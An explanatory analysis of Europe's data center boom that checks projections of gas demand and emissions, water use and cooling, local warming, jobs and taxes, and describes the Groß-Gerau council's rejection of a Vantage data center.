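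If gas plants met half of the new demand from data centers, they would emit about 205 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. Europe would also have to import another 32.9 billion cubic meters of gas by pipeline and 27.3 million tonnes of liquefied gas, 61% of it from the United States, according to *Expansão dos centros de dados na UE pode afetar segurança energética* in Diário de Notícias.

The emissions figure is easy to mistake for a yearly one. These steps reproduce it almost exactly, though the group may have calculated it differently:

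1. Consumption rises in equal steps from 2027 until it is 239 TWh higher in 2032.
2. The increases add up to 836 TWh over the six years.
3. Gas plants supply half, or 418 TWh.
4. They emit 490 grams per kilowatt-hour, a common estimate that includes emissions from producing the gas.

The result is 205 million tonnes over six years, including about 59 million in 2032. The import figures are consistent with the same calculation. They total about 70 billion cubic meters, roughly what efficient gas plants would burn to generate 418 TWh. The gas would cost around €60 per megawatt-hour. European wholesale prices averaged less than €40 in 2025, and the bill would be much smaller if gas returned to that price.

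The bigger problem is that Beyond Fossil Fuels starts from 119.4 TWh, which is higher than the official figure for 2024 (68 TWh) and even the forecast for 2030.

The figure of 119.4 TWh is based on an assumed current capacity of 16.76 GW, according to ABC Color's *Expansión de centros de datos en la UE puede afectar seguridad energética* (2026). That capacity would use 146.8 TWh at full power all year, so the figure implies a load factor of 81%.

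The capacity figure, 16.76 GW, is also higher than the others. The Commission counts 12.4 GW, and Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives With New Energy Obligations* (2026) gives roughly 10 GW. The 16.76 GW may cover whole sites, since the Commission's 12.4 GW of IT load would come to almost exactly that at a PUE of 1.35. In that case, though, the official 68 TWh implies a load factor of only 46%. If the 16.76 GW is IT load instead, the implied use of the servers is about 60%, which is unremarkable, but the capacity is a third higher than the Commission's.

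If 16.76 GW covers whole sites, the 81% load factor also contradicts other campaigners' claims that data centers are underused, such as Leitmotiv's estimate of about 40% utilization in the Netherlands. A data center that is 40% full cannot draw 81% of its maximum power. At a load factor of 40%, 16.76 GW would use 59 TWh a year, and tripling that capacity would add 117 TWh.

Irish figures also suggest that 81% is too high for an average load factor. Last year, data centers in Ireland used 60% of the electricity that their operators had projected in license applications, according to The Journal's *Ireland’s data centres aren’t running at full capacity*. Amazon's sites used 51%, Microsoft's 81%, and Google's and Meta's around 95%. Load factors are probably lower than these percentages, which are shares of planned consumption, not of maximum capacity.

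Tripling 68 TWh adds 136 TWh. If everything else in the calculation stays the same, the results shrink by more than two fifths:

| | Beyond Fossil Fuels | Starting from 68 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption after tripling | 358 TWh | 204 TWh |
| Increase | 239 TWh | 136 TWh |
| Cost of gas, 2027–32 | €44.8 billion | €25.5 billion |
| Emissions, 2027–32 | 205 million tonnes | 117 million tonnes |
| Gas imports, 2027–32 | 70 billion m³ | 40 billion m³ |

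The lower figures could be underestimates, because AI data centers run closer to full capacity than older sites. Tripling the Commission's 12.4 GW would add 24.8 GW of IT load. If all of it were AI equipment running at 80% of capacity with a PUE of 1.2, it would use about 209 TWh a year. Beyond Fossil Fuels' 239 TWh is therefore near the top of the plausible range.

If gas supplies half of 136 TWh of new demand, Europe would burn about 11 billion cubic meters more gas in 2032, or 3% to 4% of what the EU uses now. The half share is an assumption rather than a forecast. Gas plants generate about a sixth of the EU's electricity, but they often supply a larger share of any extra demand because wind and solar farms cannot produce more on request. Over several years, investors can build new wind and solar farms, and the share from gas could fall.

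Beyond Fossil Fuels estimates that if the new data centers ran only on renewables, they would take about 44% of the additional wind and solar power that Europe expects to generate in 2032, Capital reports. If data center demand rose by 136 TWh, the share would be 25%. Even that would use a large amount of clean electricity that the Commission also wants for transport, heating and industry.

### What Investigate Europe projects

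On 3 December, a day after *Big tech/big threat* came out, journalists at Investigate Europe published a much higher projection. *EU's AI Data Center Boom Threatens Climate Targets As Energy Demand Soars* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that electricity use by Europe's data centers could rise from an estimated 77 TWh a year to 733 TWh. Yearly emissions would rise from about 17 million tonnes to 130 million.

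The team spent a year building a database of around 2,900 data centers in 32 countries, about 800 of them still planned. It worked with the NGO Data for Good, the consultancy Hubblo and news outlets across Europe, using commercial listings, operators' statements, national databases, planning documents and satellite images. It added up individual sites, whereas Beyond Fossil Fuels multiplied a total by three. Its starting point of 77 TWh is also closer to the official figure, especially given that it includes countries outside the EU.

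The 733 TWh figure assumes that developers build every planned site to its full capacity, which Schmidt and Joyner consider unlikely. The plans add up to more than 100 GW, close to the capacity of all the UK's power plants, according to The Journal's *The real climate and water footprint of Europe's 800 planned data centres*. The planned sites are typically more than ten times as large as those that have just opened. To use another 656 TWh a year, their power use would have to average up to 75% of their full capacity.

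The IEA expects European data center capacity to grow by 70% by 2030. If consumption grew by the same proportion from 77 TWh, it would reach about 131 TWh. The 733 TWh figure is better read as a measure of what developers have announced, including speculative projects and projects offered to several towns at once. It is still useful to grid operators and councils, which have to respond to the applications they get.

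The emissions estimates leave out PPAs and certificates. Today's 17 million tonnes work out at about 220 grams per kilowatt-hour, roughly what the average European grid would produce. If 94% of the 77 TWh were really renewable, as the operators' figures imply, and gas plants supplied the rest at 490 grams per kilowatt-hour, the total would be about 2.3 million tonnes, less than a seventh of the estimate. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the environmental group ECOS has found a gap of similar size, with real emissions up to 662% higher than companies disclose, partly because certificates hide the use of fossil fuel.

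Google's sites at Eemshaven and Middenmeer in the Netherlands and Saint-Ghislain in Belgium had the highest estimated emissions. Google declined to discuss the estimates but told Schmidt and Joyner that the figures did not account for its purchases of clean energy. It said its Dutch operations ran on 82% carbon-free energy in 2025, measured hour by hour, and Saint-Ghislain on 79%. It has signed contracts for more than 4.5 GW of wind and solar capacity across Europe, and says it has supported over 1 GW of new clean capacity in the Netherlands.

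Google's hourly measure is a much better answer than a yearly certificate. If gas supplied the other 18% in the Netherlands, the sites would cause emissions of about 88 grams per kilowatt-hour, well under half the European average in the study. But the measure also counts clean electricity that was already on the grid, so the 82% does not show how much clean electricity Google's contracts added. Google is also one of the most ambitious buyers of clean power, so its figures are a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

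The Commission told the journalists that it could not comment because it did not know their assumptions and methods. It could check the 77 TWh figure against its own database of operators' reports, though that database is incomplete.

### Gas plants built for data centers

Both projections assume that data centers take power from the grid. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that delays in connecting to the grid in Europe and the United States are pushing some developers toward gas plants on their own sites. Wind and solar provide almost no on-site power because they need too much land and cannot run on demand.

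These plants emit more per unit of electricity than the local grid, according to the same study. Many developers describe them as a stopgap until the site is connected to the grid, but by then they will have paid for the turbines and may find it cheaper to keep using them. A plant like the disputed one at Maintal, near Frankfurt, could therefore add to gas demand for three years or for thirty. A permit that expires when the site is connected would limit that time more reliably than a developer's promise to stop using the plant.

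Ireland has gone furthest in Europe toward on-site generation, partly because its connection rules push large new data centers to generate their own power. A wind farm alone cannot guarantee a steady supply, so developers tend to choose gas. The Journal reports that many of the planned Irish sites will run on it. The rules therefore protect the grid but increase gas imports. The requirement to match 80% of demand with new renewable power offsets that increase only if the new power reduces gas use elsewhere.

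Irish data centers caused more than 1.7 million tonnes of emissions last year, the broadcaster RTÉ found, and eight further projects could raise the total to as much as 6 million, according to Capital. That would be a large increase for a country legally required to cut its emissions.

Takver (2026) reports in *UK Data Centre Power Supplier Accused of Giving ‘Lifeline’ to Fossil Fuel* that the company AVK sells gas generation to data centers in Britain as a "sustainable power solution" and is pressing the government to accept gas-powered AI with carbon capture. Carbon capture would reduce emissions if it worked well, but it would not improve energy independence, because capturing the carbon takes energy and the plant would burn more gas for the same electricity.

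The president of the operators' association has raised the idea of new gas plants, as Giordano reported, and gas companies have been talking to the Commission. Bianet's *Fosil yakıt ve teknoloji devlerinin veri merkezi ittifakı* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying, counted at least 54 meetings about data centers and AI between senior Commission officials and the fossil fuel sector or its allies from December 2024 to October 2026. The group searched published meeting records for keywords, so the count shows interest in the subject but not what the companies asked for or whether they got it.

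### When a data center would reduce fuel imports

The result of a rough fuel balance for the example site depends heavily on how the operator gets its power. The calculation assumes that gas plants turn 57% of the energy in their fuel into electricity and that any gas saved would have been imported.

| How the site gets its power | Change in gas use per year |
|---|---|
| Gas plant, all year | +1,000 GWh |
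| Grid power, half from gas, with certificates from old dams | +500 GWh |
| New wind and solar plants that match its yearly use, and 80% of it hour by hour | 0 to +200 GWh |
| The same, with waste heat for 20,000 homes that used gas boilers | −130 to +70 GWh |

The ranges depend on whether the surplus wind and solar power replaces gas elsewhere. The heat figures account for the electricity that heat pumps need to make the waste heat hot enough to use.

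Gas use can fall only in the last row of the table. An operator that pays for new wind and solar plants covers its own demand, but at best Europe still imports as much fuel as before. Paul Deane, an energy researcher at University College Cork, explained to Schmidt and Joyner that electric cars and electric heating replace fossil fuels, while data centers are an entirely new use of electricity. If heat pumps used the example site's 569 GWh of electricity, they could replace about 1,900 GWh of gas. The comparison matters most where data centers and heat pumps compete for the same power plants or grid connections.

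Waste heat is the operators' best argument on energy independence. Mereu reports that the Commission estimates capturing half the heat from Europe's data centers could warm 4 million households. This would require heating networks near the data centers.

In windy regions, grid operators sometimes switch off wind farms because the lines cannot carry all their power. A data center built next to them could use this surplus power, then draw less when gas plants are running. *Data centres for grids*, by the energy think tank Ember, finds that data centers that can adjust their power use could also reduce strain on the grid and the need for new lines.

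The operators' claim can be true of a particular data center if the operator pays for additional renewable plants on the same grid, uses most of their power in the hours when they produce it, and uses the site's waste heat or surplus electricity to replace imported fuel. A permit could require all three, but neither CADA nor the EU label does. A site with its own gas plant and no use for its heat makes Europe more dependent on imported fuel, even if its operator buys certificates.

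## What host towns lose and gain

Digital sovereignty and energy independence would benefit a whole country or continent, but a data center uses the land, and often the water, of one town. In Dietzenbach, a town of about 35,000 people near Frankfurt, Google and two other companies have reserved land for data centers, and plans for a fourth large one met resistance. Último Segundo reported that Wilhelm Sauer, a resident, wanted to know what the town would gain and what the environmental effects would be.

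### How data centers use water

A cooling system carries heat away from the servers and releases it outdoors. Its water use depends mostly on how it releases the heat.

Evaporative cooling works like sweating. Water runs over hot pipes or pads, and some of it evaporates, carrying away heat. Evaporating a liter absorbs about 0.7 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site that relied on evaporation alone would need about 1.5 liters for each kilowatt-hour of heat. Real systems can need more because they also drain off some water to keep salts from building up.

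Dry cooling blows outside air over the pipes, as a car radiator does, and uses almost no water. It works only when the air is cooler than the liquid in the pipes. When the weather is too hot for that, the operator has to run chillers, which are large refrigerators that use a lot of electricity.

In a closed-loop system, the same liquid circulates between the servers and the outdoor equipment for years. Developers often mention closed loops to reassure people about water, but the loop can end either at a dry cooler or at a tower that sprays water over the outside of the pipes, so a council needs to ask which one the site will use.

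In *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026) modeled dry and evaporative cooling for AI servers in 57 cities around the world and found that saving water often doesn't require more electricity, contrary to the usual view. AI chips get so hot that operators increasingly run liquid right up to them, and the liquid can be fairly warm and still cool them. If it enters the racks at 49°C, dry coolers can work almost without chillers in every climate zone. At 40°C, they can do so on 71% of the world's land. Evaporative systems need only 33°C.

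Dry cooling had the better power usage effectiveness (PUE) in about three quarters of the combinations of climate and liquid temperature that Zhang and colleagues tested. This is partly because they assumed that the pumps in evaporative systems spray all the time, while a dry cooler's fans can slow down in cool weather. The advantage was tiny, with a median PUE of 1.075 for dry cooling and 1.083 for evaporative cooling.

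Cooling with warm liquid makes the servers themselves use more electricity, because chips leak more current as they get hotter. PUE doesn't capture this increase, so a site's score can improve while its total consumption rises. With evaporative cooling, total consumption was lowest at 31°C in Hong Kong and at 21°C in San Francisco. Older halls that cool their servers with air cannot use warm liquid, so they still face a trade-off between water and electricity.

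### What Spanish developers expect to use

Spanish planning documents estimate water use for individual projects. Sur in English's *Spanish data centres face new demands* reports that a Microsoft project in Alcalá de Henares, near Madrid, is expected to use 1,937 cubic meters a year. The Green IT project in Aragon, which would have three buildings, is expected to use about 10,000 for routine needs. If it sprayed mist into the air around the chillers at all three, it would use 450,000.

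At full load all year, the water usage effectiveness (WUE) at Alcalá would be:

57.6 MW × 8,760 hours = 504,576 MWh

1,937 m³ ÷ 504,576 MWh = 0.004 m³ per MWh, or 0.004 liters per kWh

The last column of the table assumes that a person uses about 130 liters a day at home.

| Project | Computing power | Water per year | Liters per kWh | Equal to home use by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Alcalá | 57.6 MW | 1,937 m³ | 0.004 | 40 people |
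| Green IT, no misting | 216 MW | 10,000 m³ | 0.005 | 210 people |
| Green IT, misting at all three buildings | 216 MW | 450,000 m³ | 0.24 | 9,500 people |

The last figure assumes full load, which is generous because the computers will probably use less electricity. At 65% load and the same water use, it would rise to 0.37.

All three figures are below the EU's proposed limit of 0.4 for 2030, and the first two are about a hundred times lower. The limit would allow the Alcalá site around 200,000 cubic meters a year. It would therefore not restrain projects like these, though it would force changes at many older sites.

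Spain's draft decree is stricter. It would hold larger sites to the most stringent levels in the European draft until the European ratings start in August 2027. If that means the 0.1 needed for an A, Green IT could not use misting in all three buildings as much as its documents allow.

The German economy ministry gives a much higher range, 0.4 to 4.4 liters per kilowatt-hour, according to DW. Evaporation can hardly explain the upper figure, because evaporating 4.4 liters would absorb about three times the heat that one kilowatt-hour of electricity produces. The ministry apparently also counts water that returns to tanks warm, which can still be used. The modeled range for evaporative cooling of AI servers is narrower, from 0.38 to 2.63 liters. Even the low end is close to the EU limit, so a site that evaporates water nearly all year would exceed the limit almost anywhere.

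Most new sites will probably evaporate water only on warm days. When Zhang and colleagues set spraying to start at an outdoor temperature of 1°C, the median WUE was 1.21. It fell to 0.37 when spraying started at 20°C and to 0.03 at 30°C.

The site takes nearly all its water in the hottest weeks, when the town has least to spare, although these yearly averages look excellent. If Green IT did all its misting on 100 days, it would need about 4,400 cubic meters on each of those days, as much as 34,000 people use at home. A permit for a site like this should limit daily use in summer as well as the yearly total.

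Planning figures are also only forecasts. Amazon asked the government of Aragon for 48% more water for its three existing data centers there, citing rising temperatures and heat waves, according to SourceMaterial's *Big Tech’s data centre push will take water*. In Britain, Computer Weekly's *Data dive* reports that most data center planning applications leave out expected water use. It also criticizes a report to the British government for exaggerating the danger with worst-case assumptions about cooling.

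### Water stress

Using the World Resources Institute's Aqueduct atlas, Schmidt and Joyner found that more than a quarter of the data centers planned in Europe would be in areas of high or extreme water stress. Including areas with seasonal stress brings the share to a third. Almost all the planned sites in Belgium, Greece, Spain and Portugal are in stressed areas, as are more than half of the 113 planned in Germany.

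These places have high water stress by Aqueduct's measure, which means that users withdraw more than 40% of the renewable supply. Schmidt and Joyner overstate this when they write that demand for water there exceeds the supply. Belgium is rainy, but its dense population and industry put it in the same group as Spain.

A data center's effect on the local water supply depends on how much water it uses as well as on the area's water stress. A site like Alcalá would make little difference even in a very dry place. A data center that evaporates water all year could strain a small town's supply, even if the area is fairly wet. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used 29% of the city's water in 2021. EurEau's *EU data centre growth must not put local drinking water supplies* (2026), a statement from Europe's water utilities, says that the effects are highly local and that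 actual use can differ from projections.

Still, the finding is a good reason to ask for dry cooling in water-stressed areas. Martina Flörke, a hydrologist at Ruhr University Bochum, told Schmidt and Joyner that in a shortage the authorities usually restrict residents first, by asking them not to fill pools or water lawns. She expects farmers and data centers to clash eventually. *Beneath the surface*, by the rating agency S&P Global, says that water stress is not a material credit risk for data centers at present, but could become one if operators lost permission to build or operate because of local opposition.

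Most of a data center's water footprint comes from generating its electricity, according to the European Environment Agency, cited in Infobae's *La expansión de los centros de datos choca con una Europa* (2026). Many power plants evaporate water for cooling. This water use matters less for the host town than for Europe's total, because the power plant may be hundreds of kilometers away. Wind and solar farms use hardly any water, so the footprint also depends on where the data center gets its power.

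The agency warns that AI data centers could use more than 1,060 billion liters of water a year, eleven times the 2024 estimate. That seems to be a worldwide figure, so it doesn't show much about the effect on any one town. In the same article, Greenpeace makes the more useful demand that each project assess its effect on the local water balance.

### Noise, exhaust and land

Dry cooling can make a data center louder because it needs a lot of air, and fan noise rises quickly with speed. Doubling a fan's speed takes eight times the power and, by a common engineering rule, adds about 15 decibels, which most people would hear as more than twice as loud. Neighbors would notice the noise most on hot nights with their windows open. An operator can install more fans and run them slowly, but that takes money and space.

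Backup generators usually run on diesel, and operators test them regularly, which releases nitrogen oxides and soot. A few hours of testing a year may matter little at one site, but more where dozens of sites are close together, as in Slough, west of London. Few European measurements of this pollution seem to have been published.

Gas plants that run all day are a bigger concern. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) used satellite data to show that turbines near Southaven, Mississippi, created an air pollution hotspot that crossed a state line. To check that construction was not the cause, the researchers also looked at the site before the turbines arrived and at a large campus under construction in Louisiana.

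The effect of using land for a data center depends on what was there before. The campus planned at Blyth in northeast England would have ten buildings covering 540,000 square meters, according to BBC's *Data centres to be expanded across UK as concerns mount*. That is about the size of Google's 50-hectare site in Kronstorf, but Blyth would reuse the site of a former power station. In Finland, forest was cleared for Google's projects.

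### Whether data centers warm their surroundings

During a heat wave in June 2026, people in Slough complained that data centers were creating hotspots above 36°C. In Groß-Gerau, near Frankfurt, the council voted against a data center partly because of worries about waste heat. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026), the scientific paper most often cited on the subject, reports that land around AI data centers warms by 2°C on average.

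A study led from the University of Cambridge used satellite measurements from 2004 to 2024 to examine 8,472 data centers outside dense urban areas, drawn from a database of more than 11,000. It compared the surface temperature at each site when the data center opened with the average over the previous five years. The increase averaged 2.07°C and ranged from 0.3 to 9.1°C. The study also found an average increase of 1°C as far as 4.5 km away, and some effect up to 10 km away. About 343 million people live within that distance.

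The study's biggest flaw is that it has no comparison group of other new buildings, such as warehouses, which could produce the same result. A satellite measures surface temperature, and a roof or parking lot in the sun is much hotter than the grass it replaced. The blogger Andy Masley calculated that 25,000 square meters of roof and paving, 20°C hotter than grass, would raise the average for one of the satellite's 500-meter squares by 2°C even if the building gave off no heat.

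Waste heat is also far too weak to explain the wider effect. Most of the sites in the study have a capacity of only about 10 to 20 MW, according to the Uptime Institute note *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026). Most of the heat rises and blows away, but even if all the heat from a 20 MW site stayed within 4.5 km of it, each square meter would get only about 0.3 watts. Masley estimates that warming the ground by 1°C takes at least 10 watts per square meter.

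The temperature jumps in the month when a site opens, even though buildings go up gradually. Masley admits to having no good explanation for this and suspects that the database's opening dates are unreliable. The jump does not support the waste heat theory either, because heat output should keep rising for months or years after a site opens.

The paper has nevertheless become influential. *Scientists have found an alarming environmental impact of vast data centres* (CP24, 2026), a CNN report, said data centers were making life hotter for more than 340 million people, although the paper did not measure air temperature. In his opinion article *How to stop data centers from grabbing too much power*, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, cited the paper as evidence of an unwelcome local effect.

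Better evidence comes from Phoenix, Arizona, where researchers measured the air itself. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes how they drove sensor-equipped cars upwind and downwind of four data centers of 36 to 169 MW between June and October 2025. Air downwind was warmer by 0.7 to 0.9°C on average and by about 2.2°C at most. The researchers could detect the difference up to about 500 meters away.

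Four sites in a desert city are a small sample, and a windy part of Europe might see less warming. But the result fits the physics, and it suggests that residents next to a large air-cooled site are right to worry about hot summer days, while people several kilometers away are not. It also complicates the choice of cooling method, because dry cooling saves the town's water but warms the air with all the heat, whereas evaporative cooling carries much of it away in water vapor.

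### Jobs during construction and after

Data centers create few permanent jobs for their cost. The Blyth campus would cost £10 billion and directly create 400 full-time jobs, or one for every £25 million, according to Clark and colleagues. Construction would employ more people but is expected to last only a little over three years. In Dietzenbach, Mayor Dieter Lang expects about 100 highly skilled jobs at Google's data center. Thorne and colleagues write that about 3,300 people in Ireland work directly for data centers, or 0.1% of the workforce.

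For a small town, 100 well-paid jobs would still be welcome if local people can get them. The figures may also leave out contractors such as guards, electricians and cleaners.

Industry estimates are much higher. *Data Center MythBusters* (2026), by the British renewable energy trade association REA, says a campus planned in Ravenscraig, Scotland, will bring nearly 2,400 long-term jobs, six times as many as at Blyth. The number probably includes jobs at suppliers and in the wider economy. Google says its €5.5 billion program in Germany will "secure" around 9,000 jobs a year until 2029 (Kaufmann, 2025, *Why Google's data center plans spark concern in Germany*). The program comes to about €1.4 billion a year, or €153,000 per job, so most of these are probably construction and supply jobs that may end when the spending does.

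techUK, which represents British technology companies, estimates that if data center capacity grew by 15% a year instead of 10%, Britain would gain 40,200 extra operating jobs and 18,200 construction jobs by 2035. Starting from today's 2 GW, the faster growth would add about 2.9 GW over ten years, so the estimate implies around 14 operating jobs per megawatt. Irish data centers drew an average of 875 MW in 2025, which works out at fewer than 4 direct jobs per megawatt. Counting contractors might close some of the gap. But new sites are also much larger than old ones, and a large site needs fewer people per megawatt, so the British estimate looks too high.

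### Where the taxes go

Lang also expects Google's data center to help the town's finances. Tara Merk of the Weizenbaum Institute doubts it, because American companies can have their profits taxed elsewhere. She told DW that the big technology companies in particular would not pay their taxes in Dietzenbach, Último Segundo reported.

The disagreement is mostly about profit. A German municipality collects a trade tax on the profits of local businesses, but a cloud company's customers usually pay a different part of the company, perhaps in another country. The company may pay the subsidiary that runs the data center only its costs plus a small margin, and that margin is the subsidiary's taxable profit.

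Suppose the 100 MW example site costs €100 million a year to run, and its parent company reimburses that cost plus 5%. The site's profit is then €5 million. At a typical trade tax rate of 14%, the tax is €700,000, or €20 for each of Dietzenbach's residents. If the services that run on the site's servers earned €100 million in profit and the town could tax all of it, the town would collect €14 million.

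The town might not get the full €700,000. When a company has sites in several German municipalities, the municipalities generally divide the tax according to wages. A data center with a tenth of the company's German payroll would bring its town €70,000, however much land and power it used. Germany already makes an exception for wind and solar farms, dividing 90% of the tax according to installed capacity. A similar rule for data centers would help host towns more than most voluntary promises.

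Property tax is more dependable, because nobody can move a building to another country. But German property tax covers land and buildings, while much of a data center's value is in its servers. Some American counties tax the servers too, so their large revenues from data centers are a poor guide to what a European town can expect.

Lang and Merk could therefore both be right. The town will probably collect some tax, but little compared with what the site earns. It may collect more from colocation companies, whose main income is rent and who are more likely to report their profit where the building is. German law keeps individual companies' tax payments secret, so residents may never find out who was right about Google. There seems to be no published figure for what a data center pays a European town of this size. techUK puts the extra tax from faster growth in Britain at £9.7 billion over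 ten years, but this national estimate does not show how much a town would keep.

Homeowners may also gain from higher house prices. Sánchez cites research from Yale and the University of Chicago that links new data centers to higher prices nearby, but counts this as a drawback, which it is for tenants and first-time buyers. The link does not prove that the data centers caused the increase, since developers may choose places that are already growing.

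### A town that gets its heat

The Finnish town of Mäntsälä gets as much heat from a local data center as 2,500 homes use, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *If You Can't Take the Heat, Distribute It*. That is a lot for a town of about 20,000 people. If each home uses 10 MWh a year, the data center supplies 25 GWh a year, about 4% of the heat that the 100 MW example site would give off.

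Google plans something similar near Frankfurt, apparently at the Dietzenbach site. Kaufmann reports that its waste heat would supply more than 2,000 households through the regional utility's heating network. For residents on the network, the heat could be worth more than the tax, depending on what the utility charges them.

Supplying heat to homes also reduces the local harm from cooling, because the heat sent through the pipes does not have to be released into the air or removed by evaporating water. But it helps least in summer, when noise, warm air and water shortages bother residents most.

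### What benefit agreements offer

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer makes promises to the people near its project. These can include payments into a local fund, apprenticeships, limits on noise and water use, cheap heat, or a park between the site and the nearest houses. According to Judge, campaigners in the United States want such agreements to cover local warming too. Judge also notes that developers use the agreements to neutralize opposition.

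British onshore wind farms commonly offer local communities £5,000 a year per megawatt of capacity. At that rate, a 100 MW data center would pay £500,000 a year. That would be a small expense for the operator but could fund a town's youth club and a bus service.

The British government published a Data Centre Covenant in October 2026 in response to growing local opposition. Developers who sign up must meet tests, including high environmental standards and investment in skills, according to Clark and colleagues. The covenant is voluntary, but "strategic" data centers that pass the tests get help connecting to the grid faster, which is very valuable to developers.

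Data centers classed as "exceptionally strategic" may generate their own power on site, for example with gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection. A developer could earn the right to run turbines near people's homes by promising to benefit the community, so the town would need limits on the turbines' emissions and a date for shutting them down.

Most Europeans seem to want data centers to be required to contribute financially. In an October 2025 poll, 83% of respondents wanted some kind of financial contribution, and only 7% thought it should be voluntary, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Summary of data centre polling in Europe* (2025). Taxes and higher electricity tariffs were the most popular methods. Those would usually raise money for a national government or the grid, so a host town would still need its own agreement or a guaranteed share of the revenue.

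An agreement needs specific terms that the town can easily enforce, such as a limit of 2,000 cubic meters of water a year, with a meter that the council can read and a penalty for exceeding the limit. A promise to "support local jobs" is almost impossible to enforce. The agreement should also bind later owners, because developers often sell their sites. A town has the most bargaining power before it rezones the land, so it should have the terms in writing by then.

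## What the opposition has stopped, delayed or changed

Some towns want no data center at all, whatever terms the developer offers, and several have succeeded in keeping them out. News reports usually measure the overall effect of the opposition with two figures, $42 billion of disrupted European investment and more than 70 projects rejected or restricted in early 2026. Both figures mostly cover events before the continent-wide campaign began.

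### Counting disrupted projects

The $42 billion figure comes from STL Partners, a consultancy that advises operators and investors. Its *Public perception and data centre delays* gives exact totals of $41.85 billion for Europe and $76.75 billion for the United States. These are the combined publicly announced values of projects that developers delayed or cancelled after public concerns arose, so a delayed project counts as much as a cancelled one of the same value.

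Of the eleven European projects the article describes, five stopped: Meta's data center in Zeewolde, Google's project in Brandenburg, a Microsoft expansion in Staffanstorp in Sweden, and Google and Equinix projects in Dublin. The other six met protests, delays or new conditions. In Abbots Langley, north of London, the council refused a campus in 2024, but the central government later overruled the council. Meta got approval for a campus in Talavera de la Reina, Spain, after promising to use less water and pay for restoring local water sources.

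Even for the five projects that stopped, public opposition was only part of the reason. Authorities refused Google's Dublin expansion because there was not enough power, and Google left Brandenburg after doubts about the power supply. The Equinix project depended on its own gas plant, which conflicted with Irish climate policy. At the other two, in Zeewolde and Staffanstorp, people objected mainly to the loss of farmland and to extra diesel generators.

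STL Partners also reviewed 50 cases from Europe and the United States to see what people objected to. The loss of rural land and water use each made up 22% of the objections, power and grid strain 21%, generator noise 10% and carbon emissions 9%. (The percentages are probably shares of all the objections, since they add up to less than 100% even though many projects faced several.)

At $1.15 to the euro, $41.85 billion is about €36 billion, or a fifth of the €176 billion that the operators' association EUDCA expects companies to invest in European data centers between 2026 and 2031. About 15 projects the size of the one in Groß-Gerau, described below, would add up to €36 billion. These figures don't show that opponents have stopped a fifth of the planned investment, because some of the disrupted projects date from 2022 and some of the delayed ones may be part of the €176 billion. The $41.85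 billion estimate probably predates this year's protests, since none of its examples is from 2026, although the American broadcaster CNBC was still quoting it in October.

Investment forecasts have not fallen. In 2025 EUDCA expected total investment of more than €100 billion by 2030, according to Monitor's *Poročilo o stanju evropskih podatkovnih centrov*. The newer forecast covers a slightly different period, but it is higher by more than that can explain.

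According to the European Data Center Monitor, authorities rejected or restricted more than 70 European projects between January and April 2026, more than in all of 2025. TVN24's *Mieszkańcy mówią "nie" centrom danych* cites CNBC for the figure. On these numbers, the monthly average was more than three times that of 2025. But developers are proposing more data centers and more people are tracking refusals, so some of the increase may not reflect a change in attitudes.

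"Restricted" could mean anything from a court order to a limit on noise. The 70 equal about 9% of the roughly 800 planned sites in Schmidt and Joyner's database. The comparison is rough because a project that a council has refused may no longer be listed as planned.

Bryce (2026), in *Europe To Big Tech*, introduced a separate database of European rejections in February, the same month that Edinburgh's councillors unanimously refused a data center. Refusals are easier to define than restrictions, but counts of them can also mislead. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) examined a similar American count and found that local groups had not opposed several of the large projects listed as blocked or cancelled. The company behind one project had withdrawn it and submitted a similar proposal nearby.

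### How Groß-Gerau said no

The American company Vantage Data Centers wanted to build a €2.5 billion hyperscale data center in Groß-Gerau, a town of about 20,000 people some 30 km from Frankfurt. On 3 February 2026, the town council voted 18 to 14 against starting contract negotiations, according to Property Magazine's *Stadtparlament Groß-Gerau lehnt Großprojekt eines Rechenzentrum ab*.

Vantage had already bought the site, 14 hectares near a railway station. A car transport company used to operate on it, so it was previously developed land, which the Commission prefers for data centers. Vantage planned five buildings, each about 30 meters high including rooftop equipment, with a capacity of 174 MW.

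The parties split in an unusual way. The center-left SPD, the Greens, the pro-business FDP, the Free Voters and the Left all opposed the project, while the conservative CDU and a smaller local group supported it. Only 32 of the 37 councillors attended, and if the other five had all voted yes, Vantage would have won by one vote.

The town had prepared a detailed analysis for the councillors. Its summary, Kreisstadt Groß-Gerau's *Ansiedlung Rechenzentrum*, covers the effects on the economy and public finances, on the climate and environment, and on the life of the town. Centrum.cz's *Německé město odmítlo investici 2,5 miliardy eur do datového centra* reports the main findings:

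- **Jobs.** There would be about 200 permanent jobs, plus 600 during construction. Another industrial or logistics company might employ more people on the same land.
- **Trade tax.** The analysis rated the likely revenue as low to medium, and uncertain.
- **Property tax.** Vantage estimated €1 million to €1.5 million a year, but only once it had finished the whole campus in 2039.
- **Surroundings.** Diesel generators would stand close to homes, and the area is prone to flash floods. The waste heat would be hard to use because of how the town is laid out.

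After a 13-year wait, the property tax would bring the town between €50 and €75 a year per resident. SPD group leader Susanne Theisen-Canibol argued that others would earn a great deal from the data center while "the tax revenue would not remain in Groß-Gerau" (Oladimeji, 2026, *Vantage Refused Approval For Data Center Project Outside Frankfurt*). CDU group leader Thomas Hlubek called the decision "disastrous" and said the town was giving up millions in tax (Brussels Signal, 2026, *German town turns down €2.5 billion data centre project by US investor*). They disagree about whether the tax is enough for 14 hectares and five very large buildings, not really about the amount, since even €1 million a year adds up to millions.

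The Greens said the data center would heat the area like 93,000 ovens or 23,000 saunas and block a corridor that brings fresh air into the town. Its full capacity of 174 MW works out to 1.9 kW per oven or 7.6 kW per sauna, and both figures are realistic. But the comparison probably exaggerates the warming. The data centers in the Phoenix study, one of them almost as large, warmed the air only slightly and only nearby.

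Mayor Jörg Rüddenklau, also of the SPD, had opposed the project and welcomed the result as a sign that the town would not give in to pressure. Vantage still had the site but could not build what it wanted there, and it does not seem to have announced another plan for it.

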